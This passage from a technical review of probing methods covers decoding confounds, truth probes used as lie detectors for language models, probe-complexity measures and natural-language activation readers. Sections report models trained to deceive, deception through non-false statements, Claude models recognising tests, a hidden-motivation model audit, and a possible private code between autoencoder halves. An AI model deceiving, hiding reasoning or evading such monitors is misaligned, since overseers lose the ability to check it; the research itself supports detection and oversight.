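where $h(x)$ is the activity pattern for stimulus $x$. Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues found that greater distances did go with shorter reaction times. Sha and colleagues instead compared the similarity of activity patterns with people's ratings of how similar various animals and objects were. In the areas where the two agreed, one dimension explained the activity best, and it ran gradually from inanimate to animate instead of dividing the stimuli into two groups.

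This is a stricter requirement than accuracy, since a classifier can separate two categories perfectly and still get the distances wrong. But it does not fully answer the objection about correlation, because an early area could have the same structure as the area that controls behaviour and predict reaction times equally well without controlling behaviour. Ritchie and colleagues do not claim that the existing results are enough to establish what the brain represents.

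### Confounds in the examples

Some of these difficulties are specific to brain scanners. Researchers who probe an artificial network can read the exact numbers that the next layer receives, so they don't have to work from voxels. But probes of artificial networks are just as greedy and just as vulnerable to confounds, which are other things that vary with the target variable in the examples.

Difficulty is a common confound in neuroscience. Suppose volunteers in a scanner apply rule A on some trials and rule B on others. Half find A harder, and the other half find B harder by the same amount. These differences cancel in the group average, so they don't bias a conventional comparison of brain activity. But a classifier trained separately for each volunteer can use difficulty to distinguish the rules, whichever rule that volunteer finds harder. Its accuracy depends on the size of the difference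 and not its sign, so averaging accuracy across volunteers doesn't remove the confound.

Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013) identified this problem in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis* and demonstrated it in their own experiment. Standard decoding appeared to reveal representations of rules in the prefrontal cortex. Reaction time differed between the rules within individuals, but not across the group. When the researchers used regression to remove its effect, the result disappeared.

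Correcting for a confound can introduce new errors. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2019) tested two common corrections on simulations and on predicting people's gender from brain scans, where overall brain size is a confound. One discards examples until the confound no longer varies with the target variable. This made accuracy too high, because it tended to discard examples that the classifier would have got wrong.

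The other correction estimates how the confound affects each measurement and subtracts that effect. When the researchers applied it to the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test examples, accuracy came out too low, sometimes below chance. This happened because the correction can push a measurement's overall correlation with the target variable closer to zero than chance alone would. If the correlation is then slightly positive in the training examples, it is likely to be negative in the test examples, so the classifier's weight for that measurement has the wrong sign. Estimating the effect from the training examples alone and subtracting it from both sets removed this bias.

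Researchers who study language models can often avoid such corrections by writing examples in which the confound does not vary with the target variable, but they have to think of the confound first.

### Truth and negation

Truth probes predict from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. Researchers hope to use them as lie detectors that reveal when a model's output conflicts with what it has internally marked as true. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's early truth probes for LLaMA 30B. The probes had three hidden layers and were trained on statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. When tested on a topic left out of training, they were between 69% and 97% accurate, depending on the topic and which layer of LLaMA the activations came from.

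The training statements contained few negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann tested the probes on negated statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell from 81–83% to 37–41% on scientific facts and from 72–77% to 43–56% on statements about companies. They then trained new probes, adding the original versions of the test statements and negated statements about the other topic to the training data. Accuracy on the negated test statements rose only to 53–63%.

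Accuracy below 50% suggests that the probes relied on a feature that reverses under negation. Let $a = +1$ if the things a statement mentions belong together, as Paris and France do, and $a = -1$ if they do not. Let $s = +1$ for an affirmative statement and $s = -1$ for a negated one. The statement's truth is then

$$t = a\,s$$

Othello has the same structure, where a disc's colour is the product of its owner and the player to move. $a$ and $t$ are identical on affirmative statements, so scores on those can't show which one a probe reads. They are opposites on negated statements, so a probe that was 82% accurate on affirmative facts should score about 82% on negated ones if it reads $t$ and about 18% if it reads $a$. The actual scores lie between these values, so the probes probably read a mixture of the two, or some other feature.

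In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) addressed the problem with simpler and more varied statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. They ran these through LLaMA-2 models of three sizes and examined the activations at the full stop, where earlier tests had suggested that the models store information about the whole sentence. In the two larger models, true and false statements formed clearly separate groups. Training on statements together with their opposites made the probes transfer better to other topics. In these models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" and the corresponding "smaller than" statements were more than 95% accurate on Spanish vocabulary. Number comparisons and translations share no obvious superficial feature, so this is much stronger evidence than accuracy on a single topic.

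Marks and Tegmark also point out that a probe's weights can point in a different direction from the one that encodes the variable. Suppose a layer has two activations, $(t + f,\; f)$, where $t$ is truth and $f$ is an unrelated feature. Truth is encoded along the direction $(1, 0)$, because changing $t$ changes only the first activation. But the best probe weights are $(1, -1)$, which cancel $f$ and recover truth exactly, since $(t + f) - f = t$. These weights point 45 degrees away from the truth direction. The difference between the average activations of true and false statements gives the direction $(1, 0)$ if $f$ is equally common in both groups. Marks and Tegmark therefore built a simple probe from this difference, and in the larger models it transferred about as well as the other probes.

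In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) accounted for the failures on negation with two directions. One, $g$, encodes truth in general. The other, $q$, encodes truth with its sign reversed for negated statements. In the notation used here,

$$h \approx \mu + t\,g + t s\,q$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation. Since $ts = a$, the direction $q$ encodes whether the things mentioned belong together, at least for simple statements like these. Affirmative statements separate along $g + q$ and negated ones along $g - q$. How these two directions relate to each other depends on

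$$(g + q)\cdot(g - q) = \lVert g \rVert^2 - \lVert q \rVert^2$$

If $q$ is longer than $g$, the result is negative, and a probe that uses the direction for affirmative statements tends to rank negated ones in reverse. If the two are equally long, the directions are perpendicular and the probe is not useful for negated statements. If $g$ is longer, the probe transfers to negated statements. Marks and Tegmark had observed all three cases in one model, where the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned in later layers.

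Bürger and colleagues trained a probe on both kinds of statement to separate $g$ from $q$. It classified simple statements with 94% accuracy. It was about 94–95% accurate on 52 scenarios in which the model itself produced a lie, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, one of the paper's authors agreed that the general direction might still be a combination of several features. Such a direction could fail when another property of the statement changes, such as its language, just as the earlier probes failed on negated statements.

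### Truth, likely text and common belief

Language models learn by predicting text, so a truth probe might only detect text to which the model assigns high probability. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it. For affirmative statements, the correlation was 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish words, but for negated statements it was −0.63 and −0.89. The negative values arise because, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. A probe that works on both affirmative and negated statements therefore cannot depend on probability alone.

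They also trained probes on probability, using text that was neither true nor false and ended in either the most likely word or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on Spanish words but worse than chance on datasets where true statements were improbable, so the models encode something related to truth other than how likely the text is.

It is harder to rule out that a probe has picked up common belief rather than truth. Marks and Tegmark used simple, uncontroversial statements, which they acknowledge cannot distinguish the two. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the problem is built into the method, because a probe needs labelled examples and researchers can reliably label only what they can check. For such examples, being true coincides, or nearly coincides, with being easy to verify online, accepted by scientists or stated in textbooks. Mistakes in the labels make this worse,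 because a probe for common belief may then score higher than a probe for truth.

One attempt to do without labels is contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced. It pairs each statement $x^+$ with its negation $x^-$ and trains a probe $p$ to minimise

$$\bigl(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\bigr)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the second penalises answering 0.5 to everything. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this on LLaMA 30B, the probes had a very low loss, but their accuracy was only 50–57%. In two of the three layers tested, the probes had mostly learned to detect negation. In the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, whether or not the statements were true. Better data preparation might prevent this failure. But a probe for what most people believe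 would also satisfy the formula, because people who believe a statement usually reject its negation.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The network first memorised individual facts and later developed a linear separation between true and false, which helped it predict what came next. The researchers found a similar pattern in pretrained language models. This is a plausible account of how truth directions form. If it is right, a probe that seems to detect whether a statement is true could instead be detecting whether the surrounding text is reliable, and tests on isolated statements would not distinguish the two.

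### Truth and the instructed answer

Researchers often train deception detectors on examples in which a model is instructed to answer honestly or dishonestly. Another possible explanation for a probe's success is therefore that it tracks the answer the task calls for. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a small game to separate this answer from the true one. The model is given the value of a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell the ally the true value and the rival the opposite.

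Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on conversations with the ally alone. The true value and the prescribed answer are the same in every example, so the labels cannot settle which of them the probe reads. With the rival they are always opposites. Jayabahu scores the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 for chance. When the probe is tested on the rival's conversations,

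$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

A very low score for truth is therefore a very high score for the prescribed answer. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had been rewarded in training for deceiving rivals, the probe trained on the ally's conversations had a truth score of 0.006 in the final layer. A linear probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

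The experiment shows that the true value was still linearly decodable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels, because the second probe also had about twice as many training examples. Training on the ally's conversations does not always produce a reversed probe. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on the true value.

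Testing a probe on held-out data does not reveal a confound if that data contains it too. Jayabahu asked Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals using 14 different wordings and, for each wording, trained a new probe on conversations with an ally. The probes' truth scores on conversations with the rival ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings had suppressed the truth. A single fixed probe, trained on a different wording, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For one wording, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986, although both were perfect on held-out conversations with the ally.

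In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes for several rival explanations of their success. They asked three models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 responses. At first, each false answer followed an instruction to play the character and each true answer followed an ordinary instruction, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. They then placed both answers after the character's instruction. In this setting, the true answer is the less likely one and violates the instruction.

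Three further tests each set truth against one other property that a probe might track. In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt made the false answer more probable. In the belief test, the model played a character who privately held a false belief but had no instruction to express it. In the compliance test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it. For instance, when the rule required square brackets, the two answers to 7 + 6 were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUROC scores on Llama 3.3 70B for six of the published probes and the one von Klinski and colleagues designed.

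| Training examples | Separate instructions | Same instruction | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
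| Replies followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Statements plus forced wrong answers (new probe) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All six published probes in the table ranked false answers that followed the instructions above true answers that didn't. Truth and compliance can easily be confounded in a dataset. For example, the chat-reply probe's training prompts asked the model to state a fact, so every true reply followed the request and every false reply broke it. Scores near zero show only that compliance outweighed truth when the two conflicted, so the probes may still contain some information about truth.

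The new probe was trained on the same kinds of statement, plus questions for which the prompt demanded the wrong answer. Its perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, because the researchers designed its training data to separate truth from these rivals. Its score of 0.98 on the test with characters is better evidence, because no such characters appeared in training. Other confounds probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three single-rival tests but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the character's instruction, so something other than these rivals must have caused its errors.

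Changing the wording is a weaker test. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports three versions of the follow-up-question probe, which ask whether the model lied, was being honest or gave a truthful answer. Their median accuracies were 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79, so the probe is unlikely to depend on the word "lie". But all three versions used the same method of producing honest and dishonest replies, so they would share any confound from that method.

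Probes also transfer unevenly between settings. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth probes transferred well between short conversations that ended on a lie but poorly to longer ones. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on factual truth fail to detect sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and that the reverse is also true. However, training on all the domains together produced a direction that worked across them. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) used more than 40 datasets and found that variety improved transfer more than the number of examples did. Variety helps because a confound that predicts the label in one dataset often fails to do so in another, but variety cannot remove a confound that all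 the datasets share.

Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception, because a statement can mislead without being false. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some language models could reliably deceive with such statements.

### Which rivals the datasets exclude

A dataset rules out a rival only if it contains examples where the rival and the truth differ. By this standard, the datasets described above rule out different rivals, but none rules out all of them.

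| Examples | Likely as text | Instructed answer | Widely believed | A rival that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative statements | Not excluded | No instruction given | Not excluded | Things that belong together |
| Affirmative and negated statements (Marks and Tegmark) | Excluded | No instruction given | Not excluded | Accepted by experts |
| Conversations with the ally only (Jayabahu) | Not excluded | Not excluded | Excluded | The prescribed answer |
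| Conversations with ally and rival (Jayabahu) | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | A copy of the bit in the prompt |
| Both answers after the character's instruction (von Klinski and colleagues) | Excluded | Excluded | Not excluded | The model's usual answer |

In Jayabahu's game, the probe can't be picking up common belief, because nobody has beliefs about an arbitrary secret bit. But the prompt has to state the bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the input instead of a judgement about truth. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid this by using general knowledge. However, they kept only questions that the model normally answers correctly, so the truth and the model's usual answer never differ. That suits their purpose, since they define a lie as a statement that contradicts the usual answer, but their probe might classify a falsehood as true if the model normally repeats it.

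If the model knows the correct answers, popular misconceptions would help separate truth from common belief, but not from expert opinion, because researchers would take those answers from experts.

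## How flexible the probe may be

Better examples can rule out rival variables, but they can't show how much of the computation the probe does itself. In the Othello toy model, a probe with a hidden layer did the last step, and a more powerful probe could do much more. Whatever a probe can read from a late layer, some probe could also read from an earlier layer or from the input, just as an unlimited decoder could read object categories from the retina. Researchers who want a probe's score to describe the network therefore limit the probe, but they disagree about how to limit it.

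### Probing without a limit

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, worked out what probing measures if nothing limits the probe. They treat it as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations $R$ reduces uncertainty about the target variable $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty in bits before anyone looks at the activations, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but a probe's average loss on new data gives an upper bound:

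$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The last term is never negative and measures how far the probe's probabilities $q$ are from the true ones $p$. A better probe makes this term smaller, so it gives a better estimate. On this view, researchers should always choose the most accurate probe, however complicated, and it makes no sense to ask whether the activations encode grammar or the probe has merely learned the task, because the two are the same.

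Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues then applied this reasoning to BERT, a language model that gives each word a vector that depends on the whole sentence. There are only countably many sentences, while the possible vectors form a continuum, so two different sentences will almost certainly never receive exactly the same vectors. If so, the vectors determine the sentence $S$, and the data processing inequality applies in both directions:

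$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S)$$

The first and last terms are the same, so all the terms are equal, which means BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same is true of an untrained network that gives every sentence different vectors, so a perfect probe would reveal something about the language but nothing about the network.

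The proof ignores the limited precision of stored numbers, but the larger difficulty is that real probes are far from perfect. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues trained deep probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, choosing the best of 50 for each estimate. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. BERT's vectors determine the word, so in theory they can't contain less information about its part of speech than fastText's do. Yet in six languages the estimated information was lower for BERT, because the probes had too little data to extract everything from its vectors. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText.

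*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) explains that the error in such a comparison is the difference between the two KL terms, so it is small when the probes fit both sets of vectors about equally well. The probes evidently did not do this in the six languages, and even the strongest available ones were partly measuring how easy the information was to extract. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues urged researchers to define and study ease of extraction instead.

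### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had already proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. In their control task for parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always count as a preposition. Nothing in the network reflects these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as

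$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tested this on the first contextual layer of ELMo, an early language model, using 45 tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, compressed to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
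| The same with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A hidden layer of 1,000 units improved accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 percentage points and on the random tags by 21.6, so almost none of its extra flexibility was necessary for the real task. Shrinking the hidden layer helped, but dropout didn't, although it was the usual way to restrain probes. Dropout randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs and hidden units during training. Low selectivity shows that a probe had the capacity to memorise a great deal, but it doesn't prove that the probe memorised the real tags.

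Judging probes by selectivity can also mean rejecting one that finds real information. Hewitt and Liang's harder task was to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. A bilinear probe, which extends a linear probe to pairs of words, was 89.0% accurate with a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with two hidden layers was 93.9% accurate with a selectivity of only 1.9. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the bilinear probe cannot extract some of the information about sentence structure, and that a less selective probe may be worth using to extract it.

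Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object that the control task is unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it has only one tag. The ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing ones that memorise badly, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

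The two groups also disagree about what a flexible probe's errors mean. Hewitt and Liang found that their hidden-layer probe often mistook singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, for plurals. They suspect that it combined separate signs of plurals and proper nouns, which the linear probe was less able to do. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues reply that more complex probes make fewer errors overall and are therefore less likely to mislead. That is a good reason to prefer complex probes when estimating how much information is present. But a probe that combines signs itself is a problem when the aim is to find out which distinctions the network itself makes, even if combining them improves accuracy.

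### Counting the bits

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort by imagining that Alice has to send the labels to Bob, who has only the activations. If they share a model that assigns probability $p$ to the correct label, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. Better predictions make the message shorter, but the measure should also account for how Alice and Bob obtain the model.

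In the version they call the online code, Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe and a training procedure. Alice sends the first block of labels without a model. Both then train the same probe on these labels, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until no labels are left. With $K$ possible labels and blocks ending at examples $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the total is

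$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $x$ stands for the activations, $y$ for the labels and $\theta_i$ for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. Suppose there are 800 examples with four possible labels, and that probes on two layers, A and B, end up equally accurate after training on all of them. The probe on layer A learns quickly and the one on layer B slowly:

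| Labels sent | Bits per label, A | Total, A | Bits per label, B | Total, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 2.00 | 200 | 2.00 | 200 |
| Next 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 1.60 | 160 |
| Next 200 | 0.25 | 50 | 1.00 | 200 |
| Last 400 | 0.20 | 80 | 0.50 | 200 |
| All 800 | | 380 | | 760 |

Without a model, the labels would take 1,600 bits. Both layers allow compression, but B needs twice as many bits as A even though their final accuracy is the same.

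Voita and Titov found a case in which accuracy was misleading. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers predicted the random tags with 96.3% accuracy and the real ones with 93.7%. The online code, however, took 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten probe designs, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

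They also tried a variational code, which explicitly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes hidden units that add more bits than they save. At each of the last two stages they examined, probes for real tags kept 33 to 75 units, compared with 137 to 481 for random tags. The two codes gave similar results here, although earlier work on images found the variational code much less efficient. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses description length for probing.

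Description length and selectivity can rank the same layers differently. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on the second (97.2% and 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). They suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so the probe there can use a word's identity instead of any representation of its part of speech. Voita and Titov's codes for part-of-speech tags were shorter for the first layer (96 kilobits compared with 115). Their codes for random tags were also shorter for the first layer (515 kilobits compared with 717), which supports Hewitt and Liang's explanation. A short code shows that the labels are easy to learn from a layer, whether the probe uses word identity or a representation of grammar.

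### Information for a limited reader

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this reader with a stated family of predictors, $\mathcal{V}$. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right]$$

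The usable information is the reduction in this loss compared with having no input, $\varnothing$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear predictors with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, the result is proportional to $R^2$, the share of the predicted quantity's variance that a linear regression explains.

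The Othello toy model shows how much the probe family matters. When owner and turn are independent and evenly split, the activations contain one full bit of information about a disc's colour. The usable information is zero for linear probes and one bit for probes with two hidden units. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a strongly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

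Processing data can increase its usable information, so usable information does not obey the data processing inequality. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encrypted messages. With unlimited computing power, anyone could recover the original text, so encryption destroys no mutual information. But the encrypted text is almost useless to an ordinary reader, and decrypting it creates usable information. A neural network can also create usable information from layer to layer, as ResNet-50 did for linear probes of image categories. The distinction between mutual and usable information removes the paradox about BERT, since the sentence and the activations can contain equal information but differ in how much of it a given probe family can use.

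A more flexible family also generally needs more data to estimate usable information equally reliably. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error depends on the family's complexity and, for typical families, shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. The theory does not determine which family to choose, so a researcher who wants to know what the next layer can use still has to work out what that layer can compute.

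### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Instead of choosing one limit, a researcher can try many and report the whole range. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, train a series of linear probes, each minimising

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid h_i) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_*$$

The first term is the prediction loss for targets $t_i$ given activations $h_i$. The nuclear norm $\lVert W \rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values of the weight matrix, and it tends to be small when the matrix uses few independent directions. Raising $\lambda$ produces simpler and usually less accurate probes. A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The area under the frontier over a fixed range of complexity summarises it as one number, though Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues advise against reporting that number without the full curve.

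Both ends of the curve are uninformative. At the accurate end, probing becomes the engineering problem of building the best tagger. At the simple end, the best representation for part-of-speech tagging is a one-hot code. This is a list with one position per vocabulary word, in which the current word's position is 1 and the rest are 0. It does best there because a word's identity is the most useful clue to its part of speech, and a very simple probe can't use much else. Someone who looked only at the simplest probes would wrongly conclude that a one-hot code encodes more grammar than BERT does.

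The choice of target variable also mattered. On simple labelling tasks, even the frontier method sometimes ranked fastText above BERT, although fastText ignores context. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues argue that these tasks require too little context to show what BERT adds. When they instead trained probes to reconstruct a sentence's full grammatical tree, BERT and similar models were far ahead.

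They also question how to measure a probe's complexity. The variational code depends on a prior, an assumption about which weights are likely before training, and a researcher could choose a prior that favours a particular kind of probe. They instead shuffle the labels and measure how many the probe can memorise, which lets them compare probes of different types. Ivanova and colleagues object more broadly that the trade-off leaves out the purpose of the study.

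### The case for linear probes

Most researchers choose linear probes because a linear probe is too simple to learn much by itself and because it imitates a single step of readout. Hewitt and Liang's results weaken the first reason. Their linear probe had about 46,000 weights (1,024 activations times 45 tags) and got 71% of the random tags right. It could memorise much less than the probes with hidden layers, but still a considerable amount.

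The second reason holds best at the last layer. A language model predicts the next token by applying weighted sums and softmax to the last layer's activations, so a linear probe there has the same form as the network's own readout. Lee and colleagues point out that the main theoretical results predicting linear representations in language models cover only this layer, so they do not justify using linear probes at middle layers.

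Most other readout inside networks involves nonlinear steps, and training doesn't explicitly reward a middle layer for making variables linearly decodable. Ivanova and colleagues note that in brains, too, many computations in dendrites (the branches that receive a neuron's inputs) are nonlinear, so a linear probe can underestimate the information a neuron could use.

Experiments therefore have to test whether the middle layers represent a variable linearly. This hypothesis has failed for several variables besides the circular weekdays. Lee and colleagues list language models that arrange numbers in a spiral when adding them, and a recurrent network that stores the positions of tokens in concentric layers, like an onion's. If a value corresponds to distance from a centre, points equally far out on opposite sides have the same value, but a linear probe computes a weighted sum, which falls towards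 one side if it rises towards the other. The probe could miss such a variable even if the network relied on it.

Linear probes can give different results even for similar kinds of facts. In two language models, researchers found linear representations for relations whose terms often occur together in the training text, such as a country and its capital, but not for rarer pairings, such as a company and its chief executive. The models might store the rarer facts in another form, or they might not have learned them well enough to store them. A linear probe can't distinguish between these explanations.

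### Probes that answer in words

The most flexible probes in use today are language models. In 2025 Anthropic introduced Activation Oracles, language models trained to answer questions in ordinary language about their own activations. A user can ask about any variable without training a new probe for it.

Natural language autoencoders don't even require a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser $A$, receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor $B$, receives only the description and tries to produce the original vector. Reinforcement learning trains both to reduce

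$$\mathbb{E}\left[d\bigl(h,\; B(A(h))\bigr)\right]$$

where $d$ measures the difference between the original and the reconstructed vector. There are no labels, so the researcher doesn't have to guess in advance which variable is encoded. The method still rests on a hypothesis about form, namely that a short text can express what matters in the activations.

Neither the verbaliser nor the reconstructor is simple, so the main constraint is the text that passes between them. If the verbaliser wrote the same plausible paragraph for every input, the reconstructor couldn't recover the differences between activations. Good reconstruction therefore shows that the text contains information from the activations, though some statements in the text may still be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations. The verbaliser and reconstructor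 might come to use certain phrases as a private code, since they train together and are scored only on reconstruction.

Researchers can check a description's claims about the input against the input itself. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example of a description that included the false claim that the input contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Researchers have no comparable record for checking claims about the model's reasoning. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods, such as varying the prompt, before fully trusting them.

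Descriptions are hardest to interpret when the reader could have drawn the conclusion itself. Anthropic used the descriptions to estimate how often Claude models recognise that they are being tested. It found signs of this on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, and on 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never mentioned a test in its output. It found such signs in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

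The contrast shows that the verbaliser doesn't simply mention tests everywhere. But benchmark problems look different from ordinary requests, so a capable verbaliser could recover the problem from the activations and infer for itself that this was a test. This is the Othello objection on a much larger scale, because the verbaliser can carry out whole chains of inference that the original model may never have made.

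Researchers can check a reader by testing it on a model with a hidden property they already know about. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation that caused dozens of odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An automated investigator then had to identify the motivation without access to the training data behind it. It succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. The autoencoders had been trained only on generic text, so they couldn't have learned the motivation from their training data.

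The test could still mislead if the verbaliser starts as a copy of the altered model, because it would inherit that model's hidden motivation and might name it from its own weights rather than from the activation it receives. This wouldn't matter to an auditor, since the motivation would be real either way, but a description produced this way would not be evidence about that particular activation. A more direct check would be to give the verbaliser activations from unrelated text and see whether the description changes.

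Other researchers keep the reader simple. The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*, uses a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts represented there as tokens. It builds the map from Jacobians, matrices that describe how small changes in the activations affect later ones, and discards groups of activations that give poor readouts. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. A linear map can't carry out multi-step reasoning, so its output is less likely to reflect reasoning added by the reader. However, a list of tokens conveys much less than a paragraph.

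Demand for readers of either kind is growing because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example and argues that this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Natural language autoencoders generate hundreds of tokens for every activation they read, so Anthropic considers them impractical for reading every token of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring during training.

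## What score counts as evidence

Even after limiting the probe, researchers have to decide how high a score counts as evidence. An accuracy of 64% may be strong evidence about a network or no evidence at all, depending on how well one could predict the target variable without the network. Researchers therefore compare a probe's score with reference points, and their conclusion often depends on which ones they choose.

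### Chance and shuffled labels

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports several reference points for one probe, which predicts which of ten emotions a written description expresses.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
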